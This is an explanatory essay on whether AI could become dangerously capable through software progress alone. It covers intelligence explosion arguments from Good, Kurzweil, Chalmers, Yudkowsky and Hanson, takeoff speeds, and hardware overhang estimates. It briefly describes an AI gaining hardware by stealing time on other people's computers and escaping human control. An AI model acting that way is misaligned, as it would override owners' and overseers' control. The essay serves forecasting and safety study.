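# Can AI reach dangerous capability through better software alone, or must hardware improve too?

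## The question and the terms it uses

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerously capable through better software alone, or whether computing hardware would have to improve too. The disagreement centres on what would happen once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, from proposing an idea to training the next model. Software changes can take effect within days or months, while a new chip factory takes years. If better software is enough, AI might soon go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Otherwise, progress will stall until better or more plentiful chips arrive.

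Suppose every chip factory in the world closed on the day AI could do all AI research, and the chips already installed kept running but were never added to or replaced. How much further would AI get? Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask nearly this question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They note that sceptics of very rapid progress usually ask whether AI could design and build better chips quickly enough, and they respond by holding hardware fixed to show what software contributes by itself. They do not expect chip-making to stop, and continued hardware growth would make progress even faster.

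### Software, compute and effective compute

In this debate, "software" means everything in AI development except the computing hardware. It includes a neural network's architecture, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, the code, and the ways of using a trained model. These ways include "scaffolding", the programs around a language model that let it use tools or work with copies of itself. This meaning is broader than the everyday one, so a better set of practice problems for a model counts as software.

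Eth and Davidson divide software progress into efficiency improvements and capability improvements. An efficiency improvement lets a new system use less computing to do roughly what an old one did. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly an efficiency improvement. A capability improvement lets a system do something that earlier ones could not do, or do it better. For example, training on human feedback turned models that only imitated internet text into usable assistants. The two overlap in practice, because a developer who learns to train a model with half the computing can use the computing saved to train a larger and more capable one.

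Compute is the processing that a stock of chips performs or could perform. Developers use it for training, which creates a model; for inference, which runs the finished model; and for experiments that test ideas for the next one. Tadepalli (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, separates these uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* because a shortage in any of them could hold research back in its own way. For example, a developer might have enough inference compute to run an enormous staff of automated researchers but still lack the chips to run its experiments.

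Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. If a developer doubles its chips and triples the efficiency of its methods, its effective compute rises sixfold (2 × 3). With the factories closed, the first factor stays at 1, so the whole sixfold gain has to come from software. Applied to training, that gain produces a model as good as the old methods would have produced with six times the physical compute. Applied to inference, it lets the developer run six times as many copies of the same model. Tadepalli uses the term in this second sense and measures effective compute in units of human researchers.

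Tom Cunningham and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the multiplication holds only if progress in algorithms is "scale-free", meaning that a new method saves the same proportion of computing in a small training run as in a huge one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). By their extrapolation, 88% of the efficiency gain they measured, counted on a logarithmic scale, came from two innovations: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that underlies today's language models, and a change in the balance between model size and the quantity of training data. The benefit of both depends on the size of the training run. If future discoveries behave the same way, a developer whose largest run can no longer grow will gain less from them than the historical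 record suggests.

Effective compute does not measure intelligence either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of feedback loops, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argued that even unlimited effective compute might leave an AI weak in fields that lack a clean way to score its answers, since much recent progress has relied on training with answers that a computer can check. Tadepalli objects to models of research that count only the quantity of labour, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and so treats capability and efficiency as separate requirements.

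An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI improving AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. It is a software intelligence explosion if it happens through software progress while physical compute stays fixed. Tadepalli's stricter definition also holds the number of human researchers fixed and requires the growth rate of AI technology to keep rising as the technology improves. Each further 1% improvement must raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however advanced the technology becomes. A single speed-up therefore doesn't qualify. If AI took over research and progress ran five times faster from then on, a year's advances would take about ten weeks, but the growth rate would have risen only once.

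### Three feedback loops

AI could improve AI by several routes, and the closed factories block only some of them. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI takes over the jobs of researchers and engineers at AI developers. It writes better training algorithms, generates synthetic data and finds better ways of using a trained model, and the improved system then repeats the work. The main delay is training, which takes about three months for a new leading model. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time.

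In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of the semiconductor industry, including Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures them, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Better technology lets the same number of factories produce more processing power. This work is all thinking and needs no robots, but it yields nothing until the factories have adopted the new technology and made a stock of new chips, which takes many months. The delay varies because factories can often start making a new chip design straight away, but must wait for new machines to be built and installed before they can use an advance in ASML's technology.

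In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips rather than better ones. They mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories. Each turn of the loop takes years because building a chip factory takes years.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to start in that order, partly because of the delays and partly because the later loops are harder to automate. AI developers already hold the data on their own work, which makes it easier to automate. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice at companies outside AI, and testing an idea there requires physical experiments. Chip production depends on advanced robotics, which is progressing comparatively slowly. The earlier loops keep running when the later ones begin, so the three types of explosion are named by how many loops each needs: a software explosion, an "AI-technology"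 explosion that adds chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also adds chip production. Closing the factories would prevent both the second and the third, because new chip designs have to be manufactured before they can be used.

Ord calls the time for one turn of a loop its "generation time". Ord puts it at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method, months for a better way of training a model from scratch, and seconds for better scaffolding. A short generation time does not make a loop strong. Ord thinks an AI that rewrote its own scaffolding every few seconds while the underlying model stayed the same would probably run out of improvements quickly. Generation times can also shrink, because more efficient training takes less time and advanced AI might find quicker ways to build factories, but Ord doubts that any of them can approach zero.

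### Fast and sudden

Takeoff is the usual word for the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length in *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

How sudden a change is depends on how sharply it departs from the earlier trend, not on how long it takes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a sudden jump by how many years it would have taken to get as far at the earlier rate of progress. If a score has doubled every year and a single new system raises it eightfold, the jump is worth three years. Progress without any such jump can still be very quick. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to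 the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In the forecast the essay describes, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known test of a slow takeoff. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which works out to a little under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling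 needs 100%. If output doubled over years one to four and again in year six, the takeoff would count as slow, even though output had at least quadrupled in six years.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so someone will build it first, and it would already transform the world. "Slow" therefore means that the upheaval starts earlier. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". The term "gradual takeoff" avoids the same confusion. It means that AI rises from human level to far beyond it through many intermediate stages, each with visible effects, at whatever speed. AI Impacts looked for historical cases that were sudden by Christiano's standard, meaning that world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier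 over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that old are rough.

The test is less useful for this question because it measures economic output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect the total. The statistics would then show a sudden takeoff once AI's share grew large enough. A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, addresses this by separating a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. If software improved on fixed chips, capabilities might rise for months inside data centres before farms or factories changed much. This would not require a sudden jump in capabilities, since Eth and Davidson assume only ordinary improvements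 that help produce further improvements.

### Three questions that often run together

Much of the dispute about software alone comes from treating three questions as one: whether software progress can accelerate on fixed compute, how far it can go, and how far it must go to produce dangerous capability.

Each improvement makes the AI workforce larger or more capable, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Progress accelerates while the first effect is stronger, but how far it goes is a separate question. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) separates several features of the curve of progress: the length of the handover from human to AI researchers, the speed-up during it, the acceleration after it, the peak growth rate and the final plateau. Ord lists ceilings at which progress might stop: the limits of intelligence itself, of silicon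 chips, of neural networks, of the available training data, or of the particular AI that started the process, which might stall before it reached any of the others. Progress could therefore accelerate sharply but briefly. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and further progress depends on the hardware loops.

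Dangerous capability means the ability to cause society-wide harm or permanently escape human control, by any physical means. The economics of research has little effect on where that threshold lies. AI might cross it before it can automate any research, or better software on existing chips might not be enough to reach it.

An answer to one question therefore does not settle the others. The technology writer Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which amounts to a "no" on acceleration. Naam still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published that essay on the blog Noahpinion, wrote in an introduction to it that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion. Two months later, in *Does it really matter if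 there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that the explosion was the right subject for a discussion of safety. Someone could also accept that software would accelerate but deny the danger because they think the ceiling on capability is low.

These questions have become practical because AI already does a good deal of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of approved code written by AI at the developer Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can finish in hours or days. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan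 cautions that handing tasks to AI is different from making progress faster, and researchers still dispute how much faster progress has become. Extrapolating recent trends, Chan and colleagues tentatively expect that by the middle of 2028 AI will manage research projects that take a human months. If better software is enough, governments have less time to prepare and fewer tools. Eth and Davidson observe that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computing hardware, but a developer in a software explosion could multiply its AI's abilities without buying more chips.

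## Kurzweil's broad acceleration and Good's intelligence explosion

Expectations of very fast AI progress grew out of two separate ideas. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, argued that technology as a whole accelerates, citing the falling price of computing as his main evidence. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would start a chain of ever better ones. Writers often call both ideas "the singularity", but they depend on hardware differently. If the chip factories closed, the trend Kurzweil used to date his predictions would stop, while Good's argument would still apply to everything a machine could improve without new chips.

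### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people misjudge the future because they expect change to continue at the pace they have recently experienced. He estimated that the pace doubles about every ten years, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

The acceleration comes from feedback, since each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next. Kurzweil noted in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper but designed later ones on computers that worked out many of the details. People invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful for its price, which adds a second feedback.

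Kurzweil's essay turns this into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that

dW/dt = kW,

where k is a constant. Both quantities then grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes

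dW/dt = kNW.

The growth rate is now kN, which keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth and found it in the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. These equations have no separate term for software. If the factories closed, V would stop rising however much W grew, because nobody could build the new designs.

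No single technology can sustain this acceleration. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he added that the search for a new method intensifies as the limits of the old one become apparent. He also restricted the law to the processing and movement of information, which he used to explain why transport had stopped improving at the same rate.

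Kurzweil's argument is weakest at the step from one curve to the next. Replacements arrived in time for four past transitions, but that doesn't guarantee another will. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises Kurzweil for treating the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

To turn a price trend into a date for AI, Kurzweil needed to estimate how much computing a brain does. The 2001 essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. If the trend continued, $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2023 and the capacity of all human brains together by about 2049. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only a little more than three years.

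Kurzweil called powerful enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain, which researchers would scan in ever finer detail. He thought machines would quickly surpass human level after reaching it, because computers work faster than neurons, remember perfectly and can copy a skill from one machine to another in seconds.

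Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI in 1999. When Science Friday asked why that forecast had fared better than those of experts who expected a wait of a century, he pointed to his graph of computing per dollar. The later date, 2045, comes from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it rests largely on extrapolating hardware. In the projection given by Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly the capacity of all human brains. A trillion dollars spent on computers in a single year would then add a billion times that capacity. Kurzweil therefore based 2045 on the amount of computing he expected by then, not on when AI would start to improve itself.

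Kurzweil did not expect progress to come from computing alone. *The Singularity Is Near* describes overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the last of which mainly concerns AI. Progress in each would help the others. For example, molecular machines would scan the brain from inside. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) takes the same view and, according to a Cato Institute review, describes AI contributing to new systems in biotechnology and nanotechnology. The book keeps his date of 2029. According to EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* (2024), it names three weaknesses AI still had to overcome: limited memory for earlier parts of a conversation, poor common sense, and a poor grasp of social cues such as tone of voice.

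### Checking the dated predictions

Several of Kurzweil's deadlines have passed. The one for 2009 comes from *Accelerating Intelligence*, and the others come from the 2001 essay.

| Due | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Computers disappear from view, and glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina | Wrong |
| 2010 | A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | About three years late |
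| 2010s | Computers read documents and understand them | Roughly right, with the large language models of about 2020 |
| 2019 | Makers of integrated circuits can no longer print finer features | Wrong; they still do |
| 2023 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | Missed by a factor of about 25 to 400 |
| 2029 | AI can do anything a human can | Not yet due |
| 2045 | Humans multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI | Not yet due |

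The range for 2023 depends on which kind of calculation is counted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, or 1.3 × 10^15 of the less precise kind that AI can use. At a doubling every sixteen months, the shortfall amounts to a delay of six to twelve years.

That doubling time does not support the law's claim that doublings keep getting faster. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing per dollar was doubling every year and that the doublings were getting shorter. The 2024 book, in a passage quoted by the Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. Unless that figure is an average that includes slower decades, growth has slowed since 2001.

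AI advanced about as quickly as Kurzweil hoped, even though computing became cheaper more slowly than he predicted. Developers compensated by buying far more computing and finding better methods. The software came from neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text, which the 2001 essay mentioned as a possibility, rather than from copying a scanned brain, the route he thought most promising. The record therefore supports Kurzweil's optimism about AI more than it supports using the price of computing to predict when it will arrive.

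### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument for an intelligence explosion into a few sentences. It has five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, such a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
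4. The machine can therefore design better machines than humans can.
5. Those machines can do the same in their turn, so human intelligence falls far behind.

Good did not state the first half of the fifth step. He added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

No step in Good's argument requires better chips, because a "better machine" could be either a new computer or a new program on the old one. Good did imagine new hardware, though. Discussing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement, he replied that it could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He also guessed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence could become ultraintelligent at double the cost, and that it would need a huge number of parts working at once, perhaps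 linked by tiny radio transmitters. His argument doesn't depend on these engineering guesses, or on his failed forecast that such a machine would probably exist before 2000.

The argument has a more serious gap, which is that it gives no rate. A machine that needed a century to design a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy every step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis, tried to supply what was missing. David Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

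- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long, which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries.
- **Extension:** AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards, meaning within decades.
- **Amplification:** AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards, again within decades.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a deliberate ban. The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they program or train it, they can probably improve the program or the training. A simulation of a human brain would be harder to extend, because making it more accurate would not make it more intelligent.

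Amplification involves Good's chain of machines and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems turn out to be no better at design, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but their combined gain is only about 21%. However, the thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred sufficiently large steps might be enough.

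Better hardware is essential to a different argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of processors. If AIs that start at human speed do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The total time approaches four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics set no limits. If chip factories closed, this process would stop at the first step. Chalmers notes that either explosion could happen without the other. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require hardware to keep improving. Fast hardware is only a reason to expect the explosion soon, since AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

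Chalmers also distinguishes the ability that improves itself from the abilities people care about. Programming ability might be self-improving, since AI systems that program well could build systems that program even better. Skill at making weapons or taking power probably isn't, so it would explode only to the extent that it rises with programming ability. The danger from a software explosion could therefore vary widely, depending on how closely these abilities are linked.

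### Three schools and the returns on intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to blending these ideas and sorted them into three schools (Yudkowsky 2007). The "accelerating change" school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology. In its strong form, it also holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The "event horizon" school follows the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. Good and Yudkowsky belong to the "intelligence explosion" school, whose strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

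The modest forms of the three schools support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Extending the present trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of AI smarter than humans, contradicts the other two schools. If Vinge is right, the forecaster cannot know what such an AI will do. If Good is right, progress will outpace the old trend because the designers will no longer think at the speed of human neurons.

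*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines whether each improvement triggers more than one other. Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which k is the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If k had been slightly below 1, the output would have levelled off.

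If k is below 1, an AI that reinvests its gains gets less each time and soon stalls. One reason to expect this is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each further step in performance. If k is just above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, because the whole economy improves AI and any single system contributes very little. If k is well above 1, one system improves itself rapidly. Yudkowsky argues for this last possibility, partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that intelligence does not become exponentially harder to improve. He concedes that this argument is greatly simplified. It also relies on evidence about natural selection, and AI researchers may face different obstacles.

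In his account of a rapid explosion, the AI rewrites its own software or gains access to far more hardware by buying or stealing time on other people's computers. Neither requires a new chip factory, because the extra computer time comes from existing chips and the world's total compute stays fixed. Only later would the AI design molecular machines and use them to make faster processors.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

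Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in late 2008. They disagreed mainly about whether one project could advance faster than all the others. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013); "foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and then described Douglas Engelbart, the person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s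 and broke up.

Engelbart had the right ideas, but Hanson doubted that a visit to the future would have helped him much. Most tools need a few large insights and "thousands of small insights", which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the AI revolution that Hanson expected to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people built on each other's inventions. Such a revolution need not be slow. In earlier work that Yudkowsky cites, Hanson calculated that an economy run by simulated human brains could double in size every month to a year.

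Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was weak because a better mouse helped the engineers only a little and left their brains unchanged. An AI that improves its own design does its next work with a better mind, so a few deep insights could carry one project far ahead before others caught up. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build on their successes any more strongly than teams of humans with tools.

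Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that a leader's advantage grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if rivals can learn what the leader is doing. Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations account for most of the measured gain in training efficiency, which favours Yudkowsky on the first point. But Google researchers published one of the two, the transformer, in 2017, and other developers adopted it, much as Hanson would have expected. Publication would spread the gains less evenly if an AI made many such discoveries inside one company within weeks.

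### When software and chips improve together

Kurzweil's broad acceleration and Good's intelligence explosion are hardest to tell apart in the case most like the present, where AI improves software while chips also get better every year. Suppose that each year new chips give a developer 40% more compute and software efficiency triples, so effective compute grows 4.2-fold. After AI takes over the research, software efficiency rises tenfold in the first year and fiftyfold in the second, while chips still add 40% a year. Effective compute then grows 14-fold in the first year and 70-fold in the second.

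This could count as either Kurzweil's accelerating returns or Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's 2001 essay even includes Good's loop, imagining a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who would use their abilities to become more intelligent still. Kurzweil would have to predict that total progress stays close to a curve drawn before AI took over, and that genetics and nanotechnology speed up alongside AI. Yudkowsky would have to predict a sharp break, with progress rising well above that curve before new factories could have contributed. A 70-fold gain in one year, after a long run of 4.2-fold years, would fit Yudkowsky's prediction better than Kurzweil's.

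Good claims less than Kurzweil. He would expect each generation of machines to design a better one, through improvements to either software or hardware. His view would be undermined only by a machine that was better than human designers but could not design a machine better than itself. Chalmers's argument requires that the gains from one generation to the next not shrink too soon. Hanson would predict that the fiftyfold gain came from many small improvements, and that several companies had most of them at about the same time.

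Dividing the total into its two factors shows that software did most of the accelerating, but not that it could have done so alone. The new chips may have let the AI run the experiments that led to its discoveries. In that case, this would be what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion. A better test would be a developer cut off from new chips while its rivals kept buying them. If Yudkowsky is right, that developer's software should keep accelerating on the chips it has. Kurzweil's equations, extended from the design of computers to the design of AI, imply that with fixed computing power, knowledge would still accumulate, but only at a constant rate.

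## Whether enough hardware already exists when the software arrives

If the chip factories closed, the impact of a powerful new AI would depend on how many copies the existing chips could run. A single artificial researcher would hardly speed up the field, but a million started in the same week might transform it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which developers can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as they have the software. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI is very expensive to run, so it stays rare for a while.

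### Why a late arrival would be sharper

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford worked out how an overhang would affect the speed of an intelligence explosion. They started from an argument by several AI researchers that processors more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would then probably write human-level AI within another twenty years, so it should exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because people can own a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right and the software came late.

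Sandberg summarised their answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). It rests on the premise that what an AI can do scales with its hardware, because more hardware lets it run faster, think better or work as more copies. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford, leaving none for extra copies, so the AI workforce can grow only as fast as hardware does. If the software comes late, because the necessary insights are rare, hardware will have kept getting cheaper, and the makers can run a great many copies at once.

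A little algebra shows the size of the difference. Let H be the computing power that a project can afford and h the power that one human-level copy needs. The project can run

N = H/h

copies. Suppose H doubles every two years. If the software arrives just as H reaches h, the project starts with one copy and has 32 after ten years. If it arrives twenty years later, H has doubled ten times and the project starts with about 1,000 copies. An early singularity is therefore softer, meaning slower and more predictable, while a late one is sharper. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

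Sandberg considered AI more dangerous if the software arrives late, when there is already plenty of hardware to run it. That would catch most societies unprepared and give whoever came first a strong reason to cut corners on safety. People who think that AI software is very hard to write often conclude instead that there is little to worry about. Sandberg doubted that either of the obvious remedies, speeding up work on AI software or slowing the improvement of chips, was practical.

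The argument assumes that h is fixed, but better software can lower it. If no new chips are coming but AI researchers halve the computing that each copy needs every few months, N grows quickly even though H does not. Takeoff may therefore not be gradual even if the software arrives early. The overhang sets the number of AI researchers at the start, and later growth depends on how fast they can improve the software.

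### What deep learning changed

The link between hardware and AI performance looked weak in 2010. Sandberg noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has made the link much stronger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about four- or fivefold a year, and describes this growth as the key physical trend behind progress at the leading developers. The premise that AI improves with hardware is therefore better supported than when Shulman and Sandberg proposed it, although ten times the hardware need not produce ten times the useful intelligence.

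The other premises fit less well because they treat hardware and software as arriving separately. A neural network gets its abilities from training, which takes an enormous amount of computing. As in the early case, developers are limited by what they can afford, but they spend the money on creating the model, and one copy of the finished model needs only a tiny part of their chips. Software can therefore arrive about as early as anyone can afford to create it and still have plenty of hardware to run on, a combination the 2010 argument did not consider.

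Chips have not piled up unused, as they might if the software arrived late. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. To run a large number of AI researchers, a developer would have to take chips away from paying customers. That would be expensive, but faster than building a chip factory, which takes years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was already doubling roughly every month.

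Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with a sufficiently valuable AI could also try to rent some of the rest.

### How much computing a brain needs

Whether the software is early or late depends on how much hardware a human-level mind requires. The brain is the only working example, and Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate its needs. Joseph Carlsmith measured computing in floating point operations, which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions, and compared four methods:

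- Count the operations needed to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce what it does.
- Take a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for computing to set an upper bound.
- Infer its computing capacity from how much information moves between its parts.

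Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's cells and connections, which suggests that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second would be enough. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 falls within Carlsmith's range.

A leading developer now has far more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this unit compares chips by their peak rate of low-precision, 8-bit operations. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 of these per second, so the fleet could perform about 3.5 × 10^21 per second. That would match 3.5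 million brains if each brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 35,000 if each performs 10^17, but only three or four if each performs 10^21.

Chips rarely reach their peak rate, and many are busy with training and experiments. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, counted only the chips OpenAI then used for running models and assumed they achieved 5–30% of their peak. That left about 10^25 operations a day, enough to match roughly 100,000 brains if each performs 10^15 operations per second.

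By Carlsmith's central estimate, hardware that could run one human-level mind has existed since at least 2008, when the fastest supercomputer reached 10^15 operations per second. By 2020, ten Nvidia chips costing about $100,000 could match that speed. But Carlsmith cautioned that the estimate assumes the right software and enough memory that can be accessed quickly enough. It also covers only running a mind, and training takes far more computation. One image-recognition network he cites needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train.

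### The overhang that training creates

An overhang is likely because training a model takes a large cluster of chips. A developer that has just trained a model already owns or rents such a cluster, and can use the same chips to run the model.

Training takes about 6 operations for each token and each parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers inside the network. Two of the six go on running the network to predict the next token, and four on working out how to adjust the parameters. Running a finished model requires only the prediction, so it takes about 2. If a model has P parameters and trains on D tokens, training takes 6PD operations. The same number of operations would let the finished model generate

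6PD / 2P = 3D

tokens. The number of parameters cancels out, so the result is the same for a small model and a huge one.

Suppose a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same cluster could run the model to generate about 45 trillion tokens, or 500 billion a day. A worker who thinks at 10 tokens a second for 8 hours a day produces 288,000 tokens a day, so the cluster could do as much thinking as about 1.7 million workers.

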